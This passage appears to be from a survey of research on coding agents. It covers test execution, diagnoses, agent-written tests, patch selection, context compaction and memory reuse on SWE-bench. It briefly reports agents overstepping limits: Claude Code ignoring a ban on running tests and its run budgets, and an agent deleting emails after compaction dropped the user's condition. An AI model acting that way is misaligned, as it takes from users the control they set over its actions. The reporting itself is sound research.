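Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, measured what execution contributes to a complete agent. They first counted test runs in 7,745 public trajectories from the SWE-bench leaderboards, covering four harnesses and twelve models. The agents ran tests 8.8 times per task on average. Averages for each pairing of model and harness ranged from 2.0 for GPT-5.2 in mini-SWE-agent to 18.7 for two models in OpenHands. Tests passed more often later in a trajectory. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenHands, 42% of early test runs passed and 72% of late ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that the agents come to understand the problem better, but the rate would also rise because later tests run on repaired code.

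The researchers then kept each agent fixed and changed only its access to execution. The comparison between Agentless and SWE-agent could not isolate the effect of execution, because Agentless also removed the loop. The three agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each attempted 200 tasks under five conditions, for a total of 3,000 attempts. In the strictest condition, the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the researchers did not install the project's dependencies. Two other conditions limited the agent to one or three test runs, and another only warned it that each run had a cost.

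| Tasks resolved out of 100 | Prohibited | Budget of one | Budget of three | Cost warning | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

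Prohibiting execution lowered the two commercial agents' results by 1.25 points on average. It reduced Claude Code's token use by 56% to 62% and its running time by about half, but reduced Codex's token use by between 1% and 14%. OpenCode did best when limited to one run. When it could test freely, the output took up too much of its 65,000-token context window, and it produced a patch for only about half the tasks, compared with three-quarters when limited to one run.

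The logs help explain why the commercial agents did nearly as well without execution. On tasks they solved both with and without it, they edited a correct file more than 95% of the time in either condition. Claude Code ran code before its first edit on 55% of these tasks, but only about half of those runs produced anything that could help locate the bug. In both conditions, more than half of the commercial agents' attempts consisted of a single edit, so there was often no later edit that test results could have guided.

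Agents also failed tasks after seeing their tests pass. Lin and colleagues looked at tasks that an agent had failed in both conditions and on which it had run tests after editing. Claude Code had seen its chosen tests pass at least once on 81% of these tasks, and Codex on all of them. This is a loose criterion, because it includes tasks where a later test failed. The 81% is approximate, because the paper gives the number of tasks Claude Code failed as 58 in one table and 84 in another.

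These results don't prove that execution is useless, because with 100 tasks in each comparison, a real loss of several points could go unnoticed. Lin and colleagues tested whether the two extreme conditions were equivalent to within five points, and only one of the six comparisons passed (Codex on Verified). Claude Code also ignored the prohibition often enough to get about 0.4 usable test results per task. When the researchers blocked the test commands outright on the Verified tasks, it resolved 63 instead of 67. It ignored the budgets even more, launching about six test runs per task when it was allowed one, so its results in the middle columns are weak evidence of how real limits would affect it.

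Familiarity with the bugs may matter most. The tasks come from well-known Python projects whose fixes are public, and a model that remembers the code has less need to run it. OpenCode's model finished training before Verified appeared, as Lin and colleagues note, but it could still have seen the fixes because Verified reuses tasks that SWE-bench published in 2023. OpenCode also solved so few tasks that removing execution could not have lowered its score much. Only 24% of Claude Code's patches and 1% of Codex's were identical with and without execution, which is better evidence against word-for-word recall. A model can still know a project well without reproducing its patches, so a private codebase would be a harder test.

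### Diagnoses computed from the developers' tests

The diagnosis experiment by Smytzek and colleagues points the other way. Their tool, FORECAST, adds its diagnosis to the issue text. With Claude Haiku 4.5, this produced the gain of 22 points reported earlier, averaged over five agents. The weaker Qwen3.5 gained slightly more, rising from 31.2% to 56.1%. FORECAST computes the diagnosis without a language model:

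1. It runs the failing tests and a selection of passing tests that execute some of the same code, recording branches, values and function calls.
2. It merges the runs into one tree of function calls.
3. At each function that both kinds of run reach, it scores how well each recorded condition separates the failing runs from the passing ones.
4. It keeps up to ten of the best conditions, along with calls that only failing runs make, and lists them in order of execution.

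The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (tp · tn − fp · fn) / √((tp + fp)(tp + fn)(tn + fp)(tn + fn))

Here tp is the number of failing observations in which the condition holds, and fn is the number in which it does not. For passing observations, these counts are fp and tn. Suppose the shop has one failing test with a discount of 20 and four passing tests with discounts of zero or less. The condition "`discount` is positive" holds only in the failing run, so tp = 1, tn = 4 and the score is 1. A condition that also holds in two passing runs scores 2/√24, or about 0.41. FORECAST drops conditions that score below 0.6 if it has stronger ones. The agent would learn that the function goes wrong only for positive discounts, which is a good hint about the sign.

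A perfect score is easy to reach when only one test fails, as was typical in the experiment, and it does not prove that the condition causes the failure. To find out what the agents were using, Smytzek and colleagues gave mini-SWE-agent different versions of the diagnosis. With Qwen3.5, it resolved these numbers of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, where the figures for no addition and for the full diagnosis are averages of three runs:

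| Added to the issue | Resolved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 118 |
| The diagnosis of a different issue | 119 |
| Code locations from the diagnosis | 125 |
| Ten methods ranked as suspicious by their test coverage | 126 |
| The failing tests and their output | 150 |
| The diagnosis in random order | 150 |
| The full diagnosis | 198 |
| The full diagnosis and the test output | 234 |

The failing tests and their output accounted for 40% of the gain from the diagnosis. The rest apparently came from the comparison with passing runs, which agents rarely make on their own. RepairAgent's results support this. It could run the grading tests even without the diagnosis, yet adding the diagnosis raised its resolve rate with Haiku 4.5 from 44.3% to 89.3%, the largest gain of the five. Having the right test evidently did not ensure that the agent worked out why the test failed, a weakness that Olausson and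 colleagues also found in 2023.

The main limitation is still that the diagnoses come from the developers' tests, which are also used to grade the patches. Smytzek and colleagues did not try diagnoses based on agent-written tests. Computing a diagnosis also took a median of 40 minutes of machine time and nearly 11 hours in the slowest case, though several repair attempts can use the same diagnosis.

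### Tests that encode the requirement

Lin and colleagues stopped the agent from running its own tests and the project's existing ones, whereas Smytzek and colleagues added information from tests that encode what the developers wanted. An agent's own test can only encode its reading of the issue. Suppose a customer reports the wrong price for an item that costs 50 and has a discount of 20, meaning 20%. The correct price is 40. An agent that reads the discount as an amount of money will write a patch that returns 30 and a test that expects 30, so the test will pass even though the patch is wrong.

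Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ORACLE-SWE*, measured how much the right tests are worth. They gave SWE-agent one kind of correct information at a time, taken from the developers' fix and tests. Their results for bug fixes were:

| Information given | Resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 23.2% |
| Existing tests that must still pass | 29.2% |
| Places to edit | 37.1% |
| Functions that the fix calls | 37.7% |
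| Calls leading to the faulty code | 39.8% |
| The developers' reproduction tests | 67.3% |

When the researchers replaced the test code with a plain-language summary of what it required, the benefit fell by only 4%. So most of the benefit came from knowing the requirement rather than from having a test to run. This fits the small loss that Lin and colleagues found when agents could not run tests. Better tests probably could not achieve the 67.3% in ordinary use, because some benchmark tests check details that the issue never mentions.

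Agents can recover part of the requirement themselves if the model is good enough. When a stronger model wrote the reproduction tests and a weaker one made the repair, the resolution rate was 19 to 28 points higher than with the weaker model alone. When the weaker model did both jobs, no kind of information it collected added more than 4 points. Li and colleagues also compared agent-written tests with the developers' tests. Only 20.5% of the agent-written tests fully reproduced the issue, while 55.5% missed some cases and 12.5% did not reproduce it at all. In the remaining 11.5% of cases, the agent could not work out how to run the project.

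*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with a fixed workflow built around tests. One agent proposes a patch, others use a debugger to examine each failing test, and their reports go into the next proposal. With the developers' tests, TDFlow resolved 94.3% of the Verified tasks it could run. With its own tests, it resolved 68.0% at about four times the cost. TDFlow cannot revise a test after writing it, so a bad test gives wrong feedback in every later round.

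TDFlow resolved 93.3% of the tasks where all the tests it wrote failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. Han and colleagues conclude that it makes no difference whether a person or a model writes the test, as long as it reproduces the bug. That is plausible, but the comparison is not quite fair, because a model is more likely to write correct tests for clear, easy issues, which are also easier to fix.

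The two main results are therefore largely compatible. Running tests adds little when the tests repeat the agent's assumptions, and a lot when they contain something the agent did not know. This does not explain why RepairAgent, which already had the developers' tests, still gained from the diagnosis. An experiment with diagnoses computed from agent-written tests would help separate the value of the requirement from the value of comparing runs. Anyone who reports a bug to an agent can easily supply the missing information by including a failing test, or at least an input with the correct output.

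### What agents write when they write tests

Models differ greatly in how often they write tests, and those that write them more often do not consistently resolve more tasks. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined runs of six models in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 created test files on 83.6% of the tasks and resolved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 created them on only 2.4% and resolved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them on 97.6% and resolved 63.4%. The researchers counted only Python files named as tests, so GPT-5.2 may have checked its work in ways they did not count, such as running existing tests or short commands.

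Agents use most of these files more to inspect the code's behavior than to verify it. In Claude Opus 4.5's successful runs, its test files contained an average of 20 print statements and 5 assertions. For the discount bug, `print(apply_discount(100, 20))` displays 120, and the model has to notice that this is wrong. An assertion that the result equals 80 fails automatically and can stay in the project as a regression test. Printing is still useful when the agent does not yet know what the code does. More than half of the assertions required one exact value, which the agent had to infer from the issue, so if it misread the issue, the test would check for the wrong value.

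Chen and colleagues then changed the prompt for four models, telling two to write new test files and two not to:

| Model | Instruction | Resolved out of 500, before and after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359, 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371, 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Do not write tests | 317, 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Do not write tests | 300, 291 | −32.9% |

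None of the differences in resolved tasks is statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total was unchanged because it gained 27 tasks and lost 27, which could be ordinary variation between runs. For Kimi, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2, so the large saving in tokens may come with a real drop in resolved tasks. The models also did not always comply, and all of them could still run existing tests.

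Together with the results of Lin and colleagues, this is a good reason not to require a new test file for every small fix, but a weaker reason to forbid testing. Merging a wrong patch may harm a team far more than saving tokens helps it, and the benchmark does not measure that harm.

When an agent writes a test, it helps to start from the project's own conventions. Martinez and Franch describe a variant of Agentless that retrieves a related test file to guide the model and keeps several of the best candidate tests instead of just one. For the discount bug, the existing invoice tests would show how the shop sets up prices and which cases its developers thought worth checking.

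Existing tests rarely show whether a patch fixed the reported bug, but they can show that it broke something else, as the voucher test did. Agents often fail to find the right tests. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, agents ran all the related existing tests correctly in only 52% of cases. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) presents TestPrune, a tool that picks a small set of relevant tests from the full suite. Supplying that set raised the resolve rates of SWE-agent and Trae-agent by 8.0% to 9.4% and reduced the number of steps and the cost.

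### Choosing among several patches

Test results can also help a harness choose among several finished patches. Suppose five attempts at the discount bug produce three patches that change only `pricing.py` and two that also correct `invoice.py`. A majority vote would submit one of the three and break the invoices, but the voucher test would reject all three. *EGSS* (2026) warns of such consensus errors, in which several attempts produce the same plausible but wrong fix. These errors are likely whenever an issue is easy to misread in a particular way, because every attempt starts from the same text.

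A third option is a trained verifier, a model that scores each patch without running it. Training the verifier usually still depends on execution, because developers need earlier patches with known test results. Some systems combine methods. According to *LatentSift* (2026), CodeMonkeys narrows the candidates with generated tests, then has a model choose among those left.

Verifiers seem to choose patches better than voting does, but they still fall well short of perfect selection. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), Qwen3-32B made 16 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. Picking the patch that agreed best with the others resolved 33.2% of the tasks, and using a trained patch classifier resolved 37.1%. Picking a correct patch whenever there was one would have resolved 51.4%. With a stronger coding model, the figures were 47.6%, 50.2% and 65.6%.

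The verifier in *SWE-World* (2026) predicts a test report for each patch before giving its verdict. Using it to choose among eight attempts raised the resolve rate from 55.0% for a single attempt to 68.2%. Two earlier verifiers reached 59.4% and 59.6% on the same attempts. The researchers credit the predicted report for the improvement, but the verifiers also differ in their training, and one of the earlier ones is less than half the size of SWE-World's.

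Selecting among patches helps only if at least one is correct, so the attempts need to differ. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* gave an agent eight different opening instructions, and at least one of the resulting patches was correct on 305 of the 500 Verified tasks. Varying the instructions is an easy way to avoid repeating the same mistake in all eight attempts, but the harness still has to select the correct patch.

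The evidence on agent-written tests suggests an order of criteria for choosing among patches. TDFlow's fallback rule is a reasonable model. If no patch passes every test, TDFlow submits the one that passes the most reproduction tests without breaking any existing test. This rule makes passing the project's tests a requirement and treats the agent's own tests as evidence that may be wrong. A verifier or a vote can then decide between tied patches. Since eight attempts cost roughly eight times as much as one, it is fair to compare them with other uses of the same money, such as a single attempt by a stronger model.

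## Keeping track of a long task

Even a single attempt can be expensive, because every model call resends the whole history of the run. If each turn adds t tokens, call number k sends k·t tokens, and n calls together send

t · n(n + 1) / 2

If an agent resends its full history every turn and each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the fiftieth prompt is 100,000 tokens long, but the agent has sent 2.55 million tokens in total. Doubling the number of turns would roughly quadruple that total.

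Most of the history is tool output. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found that tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average SWE-agent turn. In the example, keeping only the last ten results would cut the total to about 910,000 tokens, ignoring the model's own messages. The first ten calls would send 110,000 tokens in total, and the other forty would send 20,000 each.

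### How caching changes the price

Using fewer tokens does not always lower the bill. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) describes the discounts that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer for repeated input. The discount covers only an unchanged prefix, which Codex is designed to preserve. A change near the start, even a new timestamp, makes the server reprocess everything after it. In tests on web research tasks, caching reduced costs by 41% to 80%.

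Hiding old results changes text near the start. Suppose cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, as they do at Anthropic. With a window of ten results, every new result pushes an old one out, and the agent pays full price for everything after the gap. The harness could instead wait until twenty results have built up and then hide ten at once. For the fifty-turn example, the costs work out as follows:

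| What the harness sends | Tokens sent | Equivalent in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 2.55 million | 345,000 |
| The last ten results, updated every turn | 0.91 million | 829,000 |
| Ten to twenty results, cut back in batches | 1.35 million | 279,000 |

The window that moves every turn sends the fewest tokens but costs the most. In *Cache Engineering for Agents*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect on 100 web search tasks, where keeping only the last 12 rounds of results cost 1.85 times as much as keeping everything.

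### Four ways to shorten the history

*MarkovSim* (2026) lists four common methods: cutting old text, summarising it, storing information outside the prompt, and dividing the task among separate contexts. The discount bug is too small to need any of them. Suppose instead that forty files in the shop's code pass negative discounts, and the user wants them all fixed but has told the agent not to touch the `archive` folder.

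The simplest way to shorten the prompt is to hide old tool results. The harness replaces each result outside the window with a placeholder, such as "eight lines omitted", and keeps the model's messages and commands. The agent can still see that it opened `invoice.py`, but it has to open the file again to see the code. The prompt still grows, but more slowly.

When the history reaches a set length, the harness asks a model to summarise the work so far, then starts a new conversation with the summary, often along with the latest turns. This process, called compaction, limits the prompt's length, but each new summary has to work from the previous one, so a detail that one summary omits is missing from all later ones. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor all work this way. Some research systems let the agent choose when to compact. *SWE-MeM*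 (2026) describes one that offers compression as a tool, which the agent can call when it reaches a milestone.

The agent can keep a notes file where it records which of the forty files it has finished, what it has tried and what remains, then reread the notes after a compaction. The notes stay exactly as the agent wrote them. They help only if the agent writes them, reads them at the right time and corrects them when the code changes.

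Finally, the main agent can give a subtask to another agent with an empty history. The second agent might read sixty files to find every call with a negative discount, then return a list of forty calls. Only the list enters the main agent's prompt. The hand-off is the weak point, because the main agent never receives anything the list omits, and the second agent may never be told about the `archive` folder.

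### Hiding compared with summarising

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared the first two methods in SWE-agent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without extended reasoning, and Qwen3-Coder 480B. Runs could last up to 250 turns. One version hid all but the last ten results, and the other summarised 21 turns at a time and kept the last ten turns in full.

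| Model | Resolved: full history / hiding / summaries | Cost per task: full history / hiding / summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% / 15.0% / 16.0% | $1.12 / $0.55 / $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% / 24.6% / 24.8% | $0.51 / $0.46 / $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% / 54.8% / 53.8% | $1.29 / $0.61 / $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% / 35.6% / 36.0% | $0.41 / $0.18 / $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% / 36.4% / 31.4% | $0.56 / $0.24 / $0.25 |

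Hiding halved the cost in four of the five settings and resolved about as many tasks as summarising, or more. It did not halve the cost for Qwen3-32B with thinking, whose runs were short. The paper concludes that neither method significantly lowers the resolve rate, but in its own results for Gemini with thinking, both lowered it by a statistically significant amount.

Summaries also made some runs longer: Gemini without thinking averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 when old results were hidden instead. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. Writing the summaries added as much as 7% to the cost. Hiding old results and summarising only after a long stretch cost 7% less than hiding alone, but the researchers tested this combination on only 50 tasks.

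The window size has to suit the harness. In OpenHands, a window of ten results sharply lowered the resolve rate, and hiding older results matched summarizing them only with a window of 58. The researchers attribute this to OpenHands keeping failed attempts in the history, while SWE-agent removes some of them, so the same window holds less useful information in OpenHands.

### Stronger models and longer runs

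Later work supports the finding about resolve rates better than the one about cost. In *CliffCompaction*, Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on SWE-bench Verified with a limit of 16,000 tokens. They also ran much longer tasks from KernelBench, in which the agent spends up to 400 steps making GPU code faster. The sliding window they tested drops whole turns, not just tool results. Their own method, also called CliffCompaction, waits until the prompt is full, then deletes long tool results and shortens the model's messages without rewriting anything. At the next compaction, it discards the earlier shortened block.

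| Method | Resolved, Kimi K2.7 / GLM 5.2 | Cost compared with full history | KernelBench speedup, Kimi K2.7 | KernelBench cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 72.8% / 72.9% | +9% / +7% | 2.86× | $21.52 |
| Summaries | 70.3% / 70.3% | −23% / −23% | 3.47× | $8.10 |
| Hiding in batches, then summaries | 71.0% / 72.7% | −17% / −23% | 3.33× | $12.84 |
| CliffCompaction | 71.3% / 72.6% | −21% / −23% | 3.58× | $8.32 |

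On the short tasks, the choice of method made little difference to the resolve rate, as in 2025. But the sliding window now cost more than keeping everything, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to lost caching. On the long tasks, the sliding window performed worst and cost the most. Without any shortening, 98% of Kimi K2.7's KernelBench runs filled the context window before step 200.

Frontier models tolerate very frequent summaries. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) had the model write a new summary after every action and discarded the rest of the history. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 70.2% of tasks this way and 70.0% with the full history, while GPT 5.6 Sol resolved 82.4% this way and 84.4% with the full history. Most of these tasks are not long, though. With the full history, the longest prompt in a typical run was only 32,000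 tokens for Claude and 18,000 for GPT.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of shortening an agent's context during runs of several hundred thousand tokens. The agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt programs or trained small models. No method beat ordinary summaries written by the working model, though hiding old results before summarising came close when reproducing papers. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, starting to summarise at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made no measurable difference. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on reproducing papers with the lowest limit and about 0.60 with limits of 260,000 tokens or more. The study could have missed smaller effects because it used only a few tasks per benchmark and ran each one twice.

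Hiding old results is riskier for small models. In *Compress What You See, Not What You Say*, Zou, Wang and Hao (2026) kept only the last three results for two models with 4 billion parameters. One model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 27.5% to 17.6%. The other's fell only from 14.5% to 12.2%, but it needed 61 calls per task instead of 38. Part of the loss may come from the small window, since *The Complexity Trap* kept the last ten results.

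For a run that fits in the context window, the simplest choice is to leave the history unchanged and let caching reduce the price. For longer runs, the harness should shorten the history in large, infrequent steps. Using a cheaper model to write the summaries can hurt performance. In tests by Salle and colleagues, summaries from Claude Haiku 4.5 worked for Claude Opus 4.6 but lowered GPT-5.4's score on the research papers from 0.59 to 0.43.

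### Notes and reminders

Coding agents probably cope well with lost history because the edited code records much of their progress. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CompAct-Bench* on 96 SWE-bench tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 had solved in all three runs. They stopped each run partway, cut the history to a tenth of its length and let the agent continue with no more actions than the original run had left. They also tested it with no history.

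| Point at which the run stopped | Summary and edited code | Edited code only | Original code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

The first column averages summaries from twelve models. Early in a run, the summaries added nothing to what the agent could learn from the code, but later they improved results by about 14 points. The strict limit on actions probably makes the losses larger than they would be in ordinary use, where an agent has time to reread a file.

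A notes file could hold what the code does not show, such as rejected hypotheses, but it is difficult to get the agent to use it. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Renor (2026) tried to test notes with Gemma 4 31B, a small model, in a harness that compacted the history at about 14,000 tokens. The model wrote no notes in six trial runs. Renor therefore had the harness repeat the latest finding automatically. After each compaction, it put the last answer from a second agent, which explored the code, back into the main agent's prompt, along with any notes.

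This reminder made no measurable difference. Across 98 tasks, the agent solved 47 with it and 48 without it. With the reminder, it solved more of the first 48 tasks (29 against 25) but fewer of the next 50 (18 against 23). Two runs of the first 48 tasks without the reminder gave different outcomes on nine of them, so differences of this size are unsurprising. The combined result makes a gain of more than about 6 percentage points or a loss of more than about 8 unlikely, but a smaller effect is possible.

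The model wrote notes in only 6 of the first 48 runs with the reminder, so the test provides little evidence about good notes. At many of the compactions, the harness also had nothing to repeat. The extra instructions added about 2,000 tokens to every request, so a reminder can use up the space it is supposed to save. On one group of 16 tasks, compactions rose from 23 to 45.

Saving everything does not solve the problem either. When Salle and colleagues wrote the full history to a file before each summary and told the agent where to find it, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did no better on the research papers and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse. PMCoder had more success by retrieving old messages that suited the current step, so selection seems to matter more than storage. Notes also need checking against the code. After a compaction, the system in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) returns notes to the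 agent with a warning if the file they describe has changed. In one run, the agent used the warning to replace an outdated note.

### What goes missing and how it shows

Repeated searches are the easiest sign to spot. In the sessions that *Delivery, Not Storage* examined, agents reread content 61 times, and 24 of those times they had first read it before a compaction. Three runs accounted for 55 of the 61, and four runs had none. Renor found that 53 of 83 exact repeats in runs without the reminder came after a compaction. Some of these would have happened even without a compaction, because an agent has more earlier actions to repeat late in a run. Rereading a file is also the normal way to recover a hidden result, so it is a sign of trouble only when the agent does it repeatedly without making progress.

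Repeated failed edits can have two causes. If the harness hides an old error message, the agent sees the edit it requested but not that it failed. If a summary paraphrases the code, the agent no longer has the exact text that a search-and-replace edit must match. In either case, the trajectory shows the same edit and error before and after a compaction. Keeping a one-line record of each failure would prevent the first problem, and rereading the file before editing would prevent the second.

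A summary can also change the task. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code. Such distortions were rare, and about 90% of the failures in the study came from omissions. On SWE-bench Verified, 60% of the errors appeared in the first step after the summary and 88% within three steps, so those are the steps to inspect. But a failure after a summary may have another cause, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out. Before blaming the summary, a reviewer should find something in the old history that the agent needed and the summary left out or changed.

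Forgotten constraints are harder to notice because the agent keeps working normally. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. The agent complied until a compaction dropped that condition, and then it deleted ten emails. Salle and colleagues checked 269 instructions from real coding sessions and found that the next summary dropped 6% of those about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often infer a missing feature from the code, but nothing in the forty files would remind it to stay out of the `archive` folder.

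The loss grows with each compaction. One of the benchmarks used by Salle and colleagues has three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of them and the tenth left out about two, although the summary prompt asked for constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped far fewer than the two GPT models. The safest remedy is for the harness to store the user's instructions separately and add them back word for word after every compaction. This takes few tokens and does not depend on the model's judgement.

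## Reusing experience from earlier tasks

The user's instructions can stay relevant after a run ends, and so can what the agent learned during it. Suppose that a month after the discount repair, a customer of the same shop complains that gift vouchers increase the bill. Without a record of the earlier repair, the agent has to work out again how to set up an invoice test and which files contain workarounds. A harness can keep three kinds of record for such a case:

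| Record | Example from the discount repair | How it enters a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory | Every command, file, failed test and edit | The harness adds the old run to the prompt |
| Distilled lesson | "When a price function has the wrong sign, check its callers for workarounds" | The harness searches its stored lessons and adds the closest matches |
| Repository instructions | "Run the invoice tests after changing `pricing.py`" | The harness loads the file at the start of every run |

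A project's history seems to contain useful information, but current memory systems deliver it unreliably and sometimes cause failures on tasks the agent could already solve.

### How ExpeRepair reuses a repair

Mu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EXPEREPAIR*, built a repair system that stores both worked examples and general lessons. It follows a fixed procedure in which one agent writes a reproduction test and another writes patches. Its memory works like this:

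1. After each issue, the system stores the successful test and patch with the issue and code they were for. If an earlier attempt failed, it also stores that attempt and the resulting error.
2. The model reviews the run and writes general lessons about why attempts succeeded or failed. It can add a lesson, merge it with an old one or delete an old one, and it keeps at most 15 for each agent.
3. For a new issue, the system builds a query from the issue, the relevant code and the latest test feedback. BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, picks the three closest examples.
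4. The system adds those examples and all the lessons to the agent's prompt. If the attempt fails, it searches again with the new error message.

For the voucher complaint, the first search might find the discount repair because both issues mention the bill. If the new test then stopped with `ModuleNotFoundError`, the next search might find a repair in which the agent handled the same error. BM25 worked at least as well as embeddings. Mu and colleagues attribute this to the exact wording of error messages.

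The memory starts empty, so the system works on the first five issues from each repository without it. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the results were:

| Version | Resolved, SWE-bench Lite | Resolved, Verified | Bugs reproduced, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples and lessons | 48.3% | 57.2% | 82.2% |
| Examples only | 47.0% | 56.2% | 76.6% |
| Lessons only | 44.7% | 52.8% | 64.6% |
| No memory | 42.3% | 50.4% | 57.0% |

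The memory clearly helped the agent reproduce bugs, since a gain of 25 points is too large to be chance. Much of the gain probably came from knowing how to set up each project, because far more test scripts also ran without errors. The 7-point gain in resolved issues is less certain, since reruns of an unchanged agent can differ by nearly as much. Deleting old lessons also seems to help. On Verified, the resolve rate was 3.6 points higher when the agent could delete lessons than when it could only add them.

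ExpeRepair counts a patch as successful when it passes the agent's own reproduction test, so a wrong patch that passes can become an example for later repairs.

Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdaRepair-Mem*, kept ExpeRepair's procedure and changed only the retrieval. Their system searches other repositories when the current one offers fewer than ten candidates. It also keeps separate memories for each stage of the repair, so an agent refining a patch sees earlier patches that failed and then succeeded, not examples of test setup. It ranks each memory m by a weighted version of

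Q(m) = R(m) + U(m) + S(m) − D(m)

where R is relevance, U is whether the old attempt succeeded, S is how much concrete detail the memory contains and D is its overlap with other candidates.

With the same model, AdaRepair-Mem resolved 63.2% of the Verified tasks, against the 57.2% reported for ExpeRepair, and cost $1.52 per task instead of $1.74. It is unclear which change helped. In a sample of 150 tasks, projects with almost no memories of their own gained 3.0 points, about the same as projects with many memories (2.7), while those in between gained 11.1. The first group should have gained the most if searching other repositories were the main benefit. Luo and colleagues also removed each part in turn, but on only 24 tasks, which they chose partly by whether the compared systems had solved them.

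### When a useful memory is known to exist

ExpeRepair's results depend both on whether a project's history contains anything useful and on whether a memory system can supply it. *VibeMemBench* (2026) tests these separately. It paired new tasks with earlier ones from the same repository, and a model wrote a short record of each earlier repair, giving the type of bug, its cause, the fix pattern and a lesson. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then attempted each new task four times with a record and four times without. The benchmark kept the 111 tasks on which at least one record had increased the number of successes.

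They then gave the best record for each task to five other models, again with four attempts per task:

| Model | Resolved, no memory | Resolved, with record | 95% interval for the change, in points | Change in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1% | 67.1% | −5.6 to +5.9 | −2.7 |
| GLM-5 | 55.0% | 57.4% | −2.3 to +7.2 | −10.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.8% | 80.4% | −0.9 to +8.1 | −7.2 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 69.8% | 74.3% | −0.2 to +9.5 | −2.2 |
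| Qwen3.8-Max | 79.1% | 80.2% | −2.9 to +5.4 | −2.3 |

Four of the five models improved, by 1.1 to 4.5 points, but every interval includes zero. These gains are also hard for a real system to match, because the model that wrote the records was given the text of the new issue, though not its solution. A memory system normally has to write its records before the next task arrives.

The researchers next gave four existing memory systems (Mem0, SimpleMem, MemoryOS and A-MEM) the full history for each task. Each system chose one record, and the harness inserted it before the run. In 11 of 12 pairings of a system with a model, the agent scored 0.2 to 5.5 points lower than with no memory. The exception was MemoryOS with GLM-5, which gained 2.0 points. Only the 5.5-point loss, with Mem0 and GLM-5, had an interval that excluded zero. The 12 results are also not independent, because all four systems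 were compared with the same no-memory runs for each model. If those runs scored high by chance, all four systems would look worse.

The systems usually found relevant history but stored it in a poor form. The researchers examined 231 cases in which memory had lowered the result, and in 69% of them the record had left out the fix or buried it in a transcript. Two other models that rechecked these cases often disagreed about whether a record was irrelevant or badly written, but they also attributed most failures to the record itself. On one task in the networking library aiohttp, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's successes fell from four to none with a 334-line record from A-MEM but stayed at four with a one-line record from Mem0. Length seems to cause much of the harm. Deleting stray instructions from the long records recovered some of the lost successes, but deleting the same number of random lines recovered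 nearly as many.

The paper also concludes that a record helps a model that struggles with a task and harms one that already solves it. Some of this pattern must be chance, because in 42% of the comparisons the model had started with four successes in four attempts. Its score could only stay the same or fall the next time, with or without memory.

### Rescue and harm in project histories

For *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,869 earlier tasks for 555 new ones and graded each earlier task by how much it would help. They did not require every new task to have a useful earlier one. A strongly related task has, for example, the same root cause or code that the agent can reuse. A weakly related task offers only context, and an unrelated task offers no real help even if it touches the same files. Three engineers checked every grade, and others independently graded a large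 sample with similar results.

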